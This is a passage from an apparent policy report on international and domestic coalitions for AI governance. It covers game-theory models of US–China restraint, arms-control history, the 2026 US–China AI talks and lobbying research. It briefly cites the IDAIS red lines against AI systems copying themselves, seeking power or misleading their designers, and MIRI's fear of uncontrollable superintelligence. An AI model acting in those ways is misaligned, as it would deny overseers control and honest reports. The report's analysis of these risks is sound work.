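The weight *w* reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round worth playing. Suppose a government would otherwise give next year a weight of 0.9 but sees a one in five chance that somebody will win the AI race before then. Its *w* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it would keep its promise if cheating yielded 5 but not if cheating yielded 9.

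The worst case is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side can never catch up or retaliate. A cheater who could keep collecting 5 every year without punishment would have no reason for restraint at any value of *w*. The loser would have no later chance to win, unlike Przeworski's losing party, which can wait for the next election.

The model also covers Rawls's worry. If one government grows so strong that open competition would give it 2.5 a year instead of 1, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though nobody has cheated and the terms are the same. Once open competition is worth 3 a year to that government, it no longer gains anything from the agreement.

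Negotiators can do little to change the rivals' patience or the size of the prize, but they can improve verification. The more an AI lead is worth, the sooner inspectors have to detect cheating. At a *w* of 0.9, restraint holds even if cheating goes undetected for as long as six years when the prize is 5, but for only two years when the prize is 9.

The model is only a rough guide. Constant cheating by both sides is also a stable outcome, so the model can show that restraint is possible but not how the two sides would reach it. It treats each rival country as a single decision-maker and leaves out all other countries. In the model, one false alarm would end cooperation for good. It also assumes that both governments know the payoffs, but they may disagree about what winning would bring, including whether the winner could control what it had built.

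### What the Cold War rivals could check

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little beyond a wish to avoid nuclear war and to spend less on preparing for it. They still limited their weapons, and they were most successful where each could check on the other. In 1963 they joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries can detect from a great distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. (Both had already joined the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose parties may inspect one another's stations.)

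In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It restricted each country's defences against long-range missiles to two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. An interim agreement signed the same day as the treaty froze the number of missile launchers. Each side used satellites to count the other's launchers and radars, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers and radars from them. A joint commission discussed suspected violations. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and the interim agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries added thousands of them over the following years. The interim agreement fits well with the warning by Downs and colleagues that states often comply with a treaty because it requires little of them.

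The ABM Treaty rested on a shared belief as well as a shared interest, because the scientists who helped prepare it had spread their theory of deterrence in both Washington and Moscow. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument that missile defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. In 1972 his government signed the treaty, which made sense only if that argument was right.

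Where the rivals could not check each other's compliance, the results were much worse. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they also signed in 1972, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. By contrast, when the two rivals agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, they let each other's inspectors into their bases and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

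Soviet leaders cheated on the ABM Treaty as well. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials admitted the violation six years later. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, so it was more forgiving than the governments in the model. Staying in was probably safe because one radar didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

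A change in power and interests finally ended the treaty. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia could not afford a new arms race, and the American government wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. Rawls would have predicted an ending like this. But the treaty had lasted thirty years, more than twice as long as many coalitions whose members share values, and had survived the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

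### Research that rivals can share

Scientists from rival countries can talk before their governments are ready to. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first meeting was in England, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

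Participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. None should take actions that unduly increase its own power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

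The list gives researchers from both countries a common account of what to fear, based on reasons that don't depend on liberal democracy or Chinese socialism. But the participants signed as individuals and could not bind their governments or the companies. Some of the wording is also what Sunstein would recognise as agreement on a formula, since people who accept that a system must not "unduly" increase its power may disagree about every actual case. At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists turned to this problem and called for research into verification methods.

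CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers unofficial talks an important supplement to diplomacy. It argues that scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risks and decisions in a crisis, and that the expert consensus they build may eventually support official talks.

A larger group met in Singapore in April 2025 and published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities the following month. The group had more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from American and Chinese institutions and from competing AI companies. They sorted safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. They took no position on what governments should require, which must have made agreement easier. They also identified areas of mutual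 interest, where even competitors would gain by sharing what they learn.

Rival governments that agree on a list of research topics still have to decide which results they can safely share, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which helped turn language models into products people would pay for. In a 2025 paper on technical cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined whether joint work in a given area might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They judged research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols to be the most suitable for cooperation.

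Verification is a suitable project for rivals to share, because cooperation in a repeated game is easier to sustain when each side can detect cheating. If American and Chinese engineers worked out together how to confirm what a data centre is being used for, both countries could detect cheating sooner, and neither would learn much about building a stronger model. The engineers would still have to design the checks so that inspectors couldn't carry away trade or military secrets.

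The Cold War also offers a precedent for sharing safety technology. In 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt the idea, since an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The locks made weapons safer without making them more destructive. Much of AI safety is harder to separate from capability, because a method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

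### A coalition of enemies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until somebody can build it safely. Its governance team has drafted an international agreement for this purpose, which the United States and China would probably have to lead. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan with military alliances between rivals who faced an urgent common threat, and gives seven examples:

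- Athens, Sparta and other Greek cities against Persia (481–479 BC)
- Spain, Venice and the Pope against the Ottomans (1571–1573)
- Britain and France, old enemies, with the Ottomans and Sardinia against Russia (1854–1856)
- Russia and Japan, recently at war with each other, among the Allies of the First World War (1914–1918)
- The Western powers and the Soviet Union against the Axis (1939–1945)
- China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war, against Japan (1936–1946)
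- The United States and more than 80 partners against the Islamic State, with Iran fighting the same enemy in parallel (2014–2019)

MIRI contrasts its goal with nuclear non-proliferation, which keeps weapons from terrorists and additional countries but lets the countries that already have them keep them. MIRI wants nobody to have superintelligence, including the superpowers. It doubts that deterrence would work, because some powerful people would find the prize too tempting. Coalition members would therefore have to make unsafe development impossible, for instance by monitoring the production and use of AI chips. MIRI accepts that a halt would be expensive, but points out that at its peak the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP.

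If MIRI is right about the danger, the payoffs in the repeated game are wrong. Suppose a government thinks that breaking its promise would be worth 9 if it could control the resulting system, and −100 if it couldn't. If the other side keeps its promise, cheating is worse than restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds about 5.5 per cent, however impatient the government is. These invented numbers illustrate why MIRI can imagine an agreement in which one superpower is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other merely has serious doubts. A shared fear could make even impatient governments cooperate, but it could not replace verification, because a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway may decide to take the risk itself.

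The historical cases support the plan less well than they first appear to. By MIRI's own dates, none of the seven coalitions lasted more than ten years, and the median was four. MIRI thinks its agreement might have to last for decades. It accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat, but some broke down sooner. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, and Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in 1941, while the Japanese still occupied much of China.

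All seven are also cases in which a coalition formed. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed an alliance against Hitler but failed to agree. Although Hitler was an obvious threat, Stalin signed a pact with Germany instead and joined the other side only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, nobody can count on surviving a comparable disaster and forming a coalition afterwards.

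MIRI anticipates the objection that the threat from AI isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer with time, and suggests that people can think of a data centre full of geniuses as a hostile foreign power. The comparison may help in a speech but is less useful in a negotiation, because AI, unlike Persia or Japan, also offers the rivals medicines, economic growth and military superiority over one another.

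### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

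In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. The presidents also adopted the phrase "strategic stability" to describe the overall relationship. Liu (2026), a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that the governments meant different things by the phrase, a result she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

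The September summit in Washington produced the clearest written commitments. Each government published its own list of outcomes. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches it almost word for word, so there is little doubt about what the two sides accepted. Neither text limits what anyone may build.

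According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also said they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other quickly about serious incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

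The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and most of what people later called agreements came from what American officials said afterwards:

| Subject | What the public record holds |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' written lists from September |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of the November meeting, as something Xi said |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters on 20 November |
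| Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview the same day |

In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced guardrails without explaining what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

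The understanding Bessent described, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), goes well beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check. A satellite can count missile silos, but a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that a machine ordered. Each military also gains by deciding faster than the other, so the temptation to cheat is strong. Cooperation in the repeated game is hardest to sustain when, as here, that temptation is combined with slow detection.

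Trump has been open about wanting the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters after the September summit that the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In November, while proposing joint safeguards, he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly and keep its lead. On the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

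The incident channel still has value. CISS points to two dangers that both countries want to avoid: one of them could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and small groups could use AI to make biological weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. A government can warn the other about an accident without giving up a model or a chip, so it has much less to gain from cheating than it would under a limit on development. But each government must be willing to admit that something has gone wrong.

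Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that the two countries have sustained dialogues when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject, and see some practical or strategic value in attending. It recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. That precedent is mixed, because Beijing cancelled the meetings when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and they didn't resume until April 2024. For most of those twenty months, Chinese and American ships and aircraft continued to encounter each other in the South China Sea.

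## Do coalitions of unlike members last, and do they get results?

Rival governments return to talks partly because neither can get rid of the other, but members of a campaign can leave. Scholars of public policy mostly credit shared beliefs when alliances stay together for decades. Several scholars of lobbying have found that alliances are more likely to get what they want when the partners have little in common. Both findings can be right, because an alliance can win a vote without lasting long.

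### Shared beliefs and lasting alliances

In the late 1980s the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. The framework covers everyone who regularly tries to influence a field of policy, including officials, scientists and journalists as well as lobbyists. They defined an advocacy coalition as a group of these people who share certain beliefs and coordinate their actions to a significant degree.

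In a later chapter on the framework, Sabatier and Weible describe three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature and about values such as liberty and equality. People acquire many of them in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply to one whole field of policy and include views on how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts most, and whether governments or markets should decide. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a budget or the wording of one regulation. The church federation's view of human dignity is a deep core belief, its view that a public authority should be able to overrule AI developers is a policy core belief, and its preference for 15 days over 30 is a secondary belief.

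Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected lasting coalitions to form around policy core beliefs, the middle layer. They predicted that when these beliefs are in dispute, who sides with whom will stay fairly stable for about ten years. They also predicted that allies will agree more on the policy core than on details, and will give up details first. Shared beliefs make it easier to trust a partner. Fear of the other side also helps, because people in long disputes tend to overestimate their opponents' power and malice.

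On this theory, the union, the church federation and the nonprofit should still be on the same side for the next AI bill, but the company may not be. However, the policy core also includes views about which problems are most serious, and the nonprofit disagrees with the other two about that. A researcher has to decide which belief matters more, and could do so after seeing who left the coalition.

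There is some good evidence that coalitions are stable. Matthew Zafonte and Sabatier used testimony at congressional hearings on car pollution from 1963 to 1989 to see who took which side, and found fairly stable coalitions. A review of 80 applications of the framework, published between 1987 and 2006, found that researchers who tested its hypotheses had usually confirmed them, but the reviewers still had questions about who belongs to a coalition and why some members defect. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued another 161 applications from the following eight years, so the framework is widely used.

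The advocacy coalition framework's central claim about shared beliefs is harder to assess. Researchers regularly find coalitions whose members share beliefs, but this is partly circular because shared belief is part of the definition of a coalition. They have not settled whether members must agree on core policy beliefs or whether agreement on secondary matters can be enough. Trust, interests and resources may matter as well. John Calanni and colleagues studied American partnerships on marine fish farming and found that members tended to work with people they trusted and people who had resources, while similar beliefs explained little about who worked together. Those partnerships existed to bring different sides together, so they resemble a multi-stakeholder body more closely than a dispute over car exhausts does.

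Dowding is more critical in *The advocacy coalition framework*. He asks whether the opposites of the framework's hypotheses are plausible, and concludes that most of the hypotheses are relatively trivial and, even so, have little empirical confirmation. For example, the framework predicts that allies will agree more on fundamentals than on details, and few people would have expected the reverse. The prediction that alliances will last about ten years seems less trivial, because it could easily have turned out false.

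Many alliances aren't meant to last long. Newmark and Nownes (2025), in *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 American states and found that groups join both short-term and long-term coalitions, which tend to have ten members or fewer. A group can also have different allies for different purposes. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) describes research by Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez, who compared the ties between American interest groups in elections and in Congress. The groups formed two camps in elections, one around each party, but often allied across those camps in legislative debates, since groups can back the same bill for different reasons.

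Coalitions of unlike members may be getting rarer. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), an interview with the political scientist Jesse Crosson, reports that American interest groups increasingly take positions outside their own expertise to keep their party's other allies together.

### When unlikely partners win

In 1995, the National Organization for Women and the National Right to Life Committee, bitter opponents on abortion, both fought a clause in the Republican welfare reform plan that would have barred states from paying more to mothers who had another child while on welfare. The anti-abortion groups feared that poor women would end pregnancies for lack of money. The women's groups thought the state was punishing mothers and interfering in their choices. The 1996 law omitted the clause and left the matter to the states, many of which then adopted such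 limits.

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) is about lobbying in the years before that law. She argues that groups speaking for poor people make up for their lack of money by working with diverse partners, which lets them pool different resources and give policymakers information. We can't tell from one law how often this works. The first statistical studies found either no relationship between joining a coalition and winning, or a negative one. Later researchers separated coalitions by their membership and got more interesting results.

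Geoff Lorenz studied more than 4,700 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014, using public records of which groups supported or opposed each one. He measured whether a committee took up each bill, since most bills fail before that stage. He reports in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees were substantially more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones, and campaign contributions had almost no association with a bill's chances. Diversity mattered more when different parties controlled the branches of government, because a bill then needed wider support to become law. However, the records cover only about a fifth of bills and over-represent prominent ones.

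Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less successful on issues that drew few. Junk argues that politicians worry more about narrow support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives coalition members a reason to overcome their differences. On issues that draw few lobbyists, members still have to put effort into working together but gain little from it.

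Regulators may respond differently. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies must publish a draft and respond to public comments, which groups often sign together. Dwidar measured how much of a joint comment's language reappeared in the final rule. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation had more influence; her example was Sony and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She called the effect sizes "really striking" in Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). She found no such advantage for coalitions that joined groups from the left and right, such as the ACLU and the National Rifle Association.

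Coalitions in Dwidar's sample had more influence when an issue had low salience, the reverse of Junk's result. The two studies measured different things in different places, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An elected politician can ignore a coalition on an issue nobody is following, but an official has to answer its comment either way, and may rely on it more when few others have sent anything useful.

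Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* uses comments from 2004 to 2014 to study lobbying for people who face several disadvantages at once. Working in a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but organisational diversity and money did. According to *Power to the Partners* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, her later book draws on more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions. She concludes that successful coalitions combine diverse members with structures that help them learn from one another.

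California's records give a better idea of how large the effect might be. Committee staff list the organisations that write in for or against each bill, as they did for SB 53. One can measure the diversity of a bill's supporters by squaring each type of organisation's share of the total, adding the squares and subtracting the sum from 1. The union, the church federation, the nonprofit and the company would score 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If ten more safety nonprofits joined them, the coalition would grow from four members to 14, but its score would fall to about 0.37.

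Across 33,176 California bills from 1997 to 2018, a one-point increase in this score was associated with 20 to 25 per cent better odds of passing the legislature. At that rate, a bill with supporters of only one type and a 50 per cent chance of passing would have about a 53 or 54 per cent chance if its score rose to the four members' 0.75. Each additional supporter improved the odds by 1 to 3 per cent, a more favourable result for large coalitions than Lorenz found in Congress. Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less from their size and from their diversity.

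These findings are correlations. Groups may recruit unusual partners because a bill is in trouble, which would hide some of the benefit, or join in support of a bill that is going to pass anyway, which would exaggerate it. The California figures also count everyone who wrote in on the same side, even if they had never spoken to one another. Among the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before, more diverse coalitions were still more likely to succeed, but larger ones were not. Dissimilar groups may therefore do best when they already know each other, which would make the lobbying research slightly more consistent with Sabatier's.

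### What a joint letter tells a legislator

Most of these researchers say diversity helps a coalition because it is a signal to legislators. A legislator can't study every bill, but she can see who supports each one. If groups that usually oppose each other support the same bill, it probably has some merit and fewer opponents than most. Lorenz adds that a diverse coalition has contacts in more districts, so a committee chair can expect its bill to get further.

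More signatures may add little when the new signers simply follow another member's lead. For example, a legislator might think an incident-reporting bill is equally likely to work or fail. She knows that a nonprofit supports 90 per cent of bills that would work, but also 60 per cent of those that would fail, because it likes almost any rule for AI developers. Its support would raise her estimate that the bill will work from 50 to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). Support from ten more nonprofits that always follow its lead would leave her estimate at 60 per cent.

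The company is more selective, supporting 60 per cent of workable bills and only 20 per cent of unworkable ones. If it judges the bill independently and also signs, her estimate rises to 82 per cent (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12)).

But the company may be signing to prevent a stricter bill. If she learns that it would support half of all unworkable bills for that reason, its signature is much weaker evidence and her estimate falls to 64 per cent. She learns most from a former opponent's support when she knows what it gave up or gained by signing.

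### The price of a joint demand

Partners who disagree often have to ask for less or be vaguer about what they want. Dodyk's *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions* gives the U.S. Climate Action Partnership as an example of a lobbying coalition. Ten companies, including BP America and General Electric, founded it with four environmental organisations in January 2007. They asked Congress for a mandatory limit on greenhouse gases, which was a strong signal from such large emitters. But their target for the first ten years was emissions of between 90 and 100 per cent of the current level, which could be met without any cut.

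Two years later the partners published a more detailed plan, and the National Wildlife Federation, which had joined after the launch, left because it thought the plan too weak. The House of Representatives passed a climate bill that drew on the plan in June 2009. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership early in 2010, and the Senate never voted on the House bill, so it did not become law. The coalition had formed easily, but it lost both environmental and business members once the partners had to be specific.

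Coalitions sometimes win by making a concession. In 2019, more than 200 organisations, including clergy, unions and businesses, supported a California bill to restrict police use of deadly force. Lawmakers removed the bill's definition of when such force is "necessary", leaving courts to work out much of what the word meant. Major police organisations then dropped their opposition, Black Lives Matter withdrew its support, and the bill became law.

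The lobbying studies do not measure how much a coalition's members gave up before they made their demand. They record whether a committee took up a bill, whether a coalition got what it asked for, or whether an agency copied its words. By these measures, a coalition that weakens its demand until hardly anybody objects will look successful.

Diversity also has drawbacks inside the coalition. Junk mentions the work of coordinating and the risk to each member's reputation. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that members may still contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its breadth as a sign that it will win.

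### Many members or strict rules

The same problem is easier to quantify in treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had warned that good compliance may only show that a treaty is shallow. In 1998 they argued that international organisations tend to become deeper if they start small. The founders can agree on strict rules and admit other states once those states are ready for them. In their model all members vote on a single policy, so each reluctant state that joins pulls the result towards its own preference.

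In a simpler version, five states would accept rules of strictness up to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, respectively. If every member must accept the same rule, the least willing member determines how strict it is. States outside the agreement do nothing.

| Agreement | Strictness for each member | Total | Lowest level among the five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, one rule | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| The strictest four, one rule | 4 | 16 | 0 |
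| The strictest three, one rule | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| The strictest two, one rule | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| All five, different obligations | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 30 | 2 |

If every member must follow the same rule, an agreement among the three strictest states achieves the most, with a total of 18 against 10 for an agreement that includes everyone. The arrangement in the last row of the table does better still, and it is the basis of a reply by Gilligan (2004). *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* showed that the trade-off in such models comes from the assumption that everyone must adopt an identical policy. Two countries that have agreed to clean up a lake don't need to pollute more when a third, less willing country joins them, because the third wants to keep its own factories running and gains nothing from dirtier neighbours.

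In Gilligan's example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, total pollution falls to about 3.5. If all five join, with different limits, it falls to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, but three of the other four cut more than they would under a treaty without it, because they get something in return.

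The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer set different restrictions for different countries, and when it took effect in 1989 it already covered 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Where members need a common policy, as with a shared currency, they face a trade-off between including more countries and asking more of each one. European governments argued over whether the more committed countries should adopt the euro first.

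Gilligan's result also depends on the assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted. His fifth state would be better off outside, enjoying cleaner water through the others' efforts. It joins only because its refusal would block the treaty and prolong the bargaining. Real treaties usually take effect without every invited state, so a reluctant state can often wait and still benefit.

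Researchers who study actual agreements have also moved away from a simple choice between breadth and depth. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the dilemma probably misleading, because an agreement can be deep in some respects, such as how specific its obligations are, and not in others. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off appears when a large group of states first negotiates a trade agreement, but not in follow-up agreements.

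Giving members different obligations suits some AI rules and suits others poorly. SB 53, for instance, requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. But in the invented coalition, the company would have no reason to join if its rivals had a lighter duty. The total of 30 depends on no state objecting to doing five times as much as another.

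The total is a sensible measure for incident reports, since every additional report helps. But if one careless developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe, the lowest level of precaution matters more than the total. By that measure, the agreement among the strictest three achieves nothing, and even giving members different obligations leaves the world only as safe as the least willing member makes it. That favours wide membership, but a weak rule for the last member to join could defeat the purpose. Governments faced this choice when they widened the AI summits.

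### Belief coalitions in AI policy

A researcher applying the Advocacy Coalition Framework to AI can code letters, hearings and consultation responses to see who agrees with whom, and about what. Testing whether the coalitions last is much harder. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith looked at coalitions over periods of ten years, and ChatGPT, which brought many of today's participants into the debate, was released only in November 2022.

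In the United States, the framework helps to separate disputes about details from disputes about who should be in charge. If the California Chamber of Commerce's objections to SB 53, such as the inflexible deadline, were secondary in Sabatier's sense, amendments should win the Chamber over. If it gets its amendments and still opposes the next bill, it probably rejects state control of AI developers more generally. A researcher can't tell from a list of supporters whether they agree on more than the bill itself. Anthropic and the service workers' union both backed SB 53, perhaps because they share policy core beliefs or perhaps because their interests met on that one bill. Only their positions on later bills could separate the two explanations, and even then a company's stated beliefs may follow its interests. The same uncertainty applies to the left-right campaigns against AI companies.

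In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral also lobbied against strict rules. In July 2025 Mistral was among more than 40 European companies that asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act, so at least one participant's position had been stable for nearly two years. The governments are harder to classify because all 27 member states, including the three that had objected, endorsed the final text in February 2024. The coalitions can't be identified from that vote alone.

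China is the hardest case, because Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith developed their ideas by watching open disputes in American politics. *Policy Change in Comparative Contexts* notes that most applications have been in Western Europe and North America, and introduces studies from China, India, Kenya and the Philippines. Chinese officials, companies and scholars do disagree about AI. In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued in July after public comment, required them only to take effective measures to improve it, and exempted systems not offered to the public. An outsider can compare the two texts and see that someone won concessions, but will have trouble finding out who coordinated with whom, or whether they shared anything beyond a dislike of the draft.

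## How far do the camps in AI already agree?

Outsiders usually have to infer what coalition members share from the documents they sign. But in November 2025, two groups of writers with opposite expectations about AI published a list of what they agreed on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades. Both came out in April 2025. That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre on technology and security. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found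 none. Carlini drafted a text from his conversations with the others, and they all revised it until they were satisfied.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. Several use the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best human experts can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Shared point | Kind | What still divides the writers |
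|---|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Forecast | Whether anyone could build it in a laboratory |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests) | Forecast | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Forecast | How long the failures will last |
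| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values | Technical judgement, with a call for research | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
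| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments need experts who can follow the industry | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 11. Very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Policy | Whether such rapid progress is likely |

People can agree on a forecast and still disagree widely about the odds. All five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. But Kokotajlo thought it about as likely to arrive before 2030 as after, while for Larsen that year was 2033 and for Lifland it was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Someone who puts the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at 45 per cent and someone who puts it at 1 per cent can agree that it probably won't arrive by then, but they would want very different preparations.

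### The forecasts after one year

The writers expected AI to do very well on tests while remaining unreliable at errands such as booking a flight. That prediction has held up fairly well. Narayanan presented evidence for it in a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a machine learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. Few people would trust the second agent to handle a company's accounts unsupervised. However, these measurements come from one side of the argument and predate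 that autumn's models.

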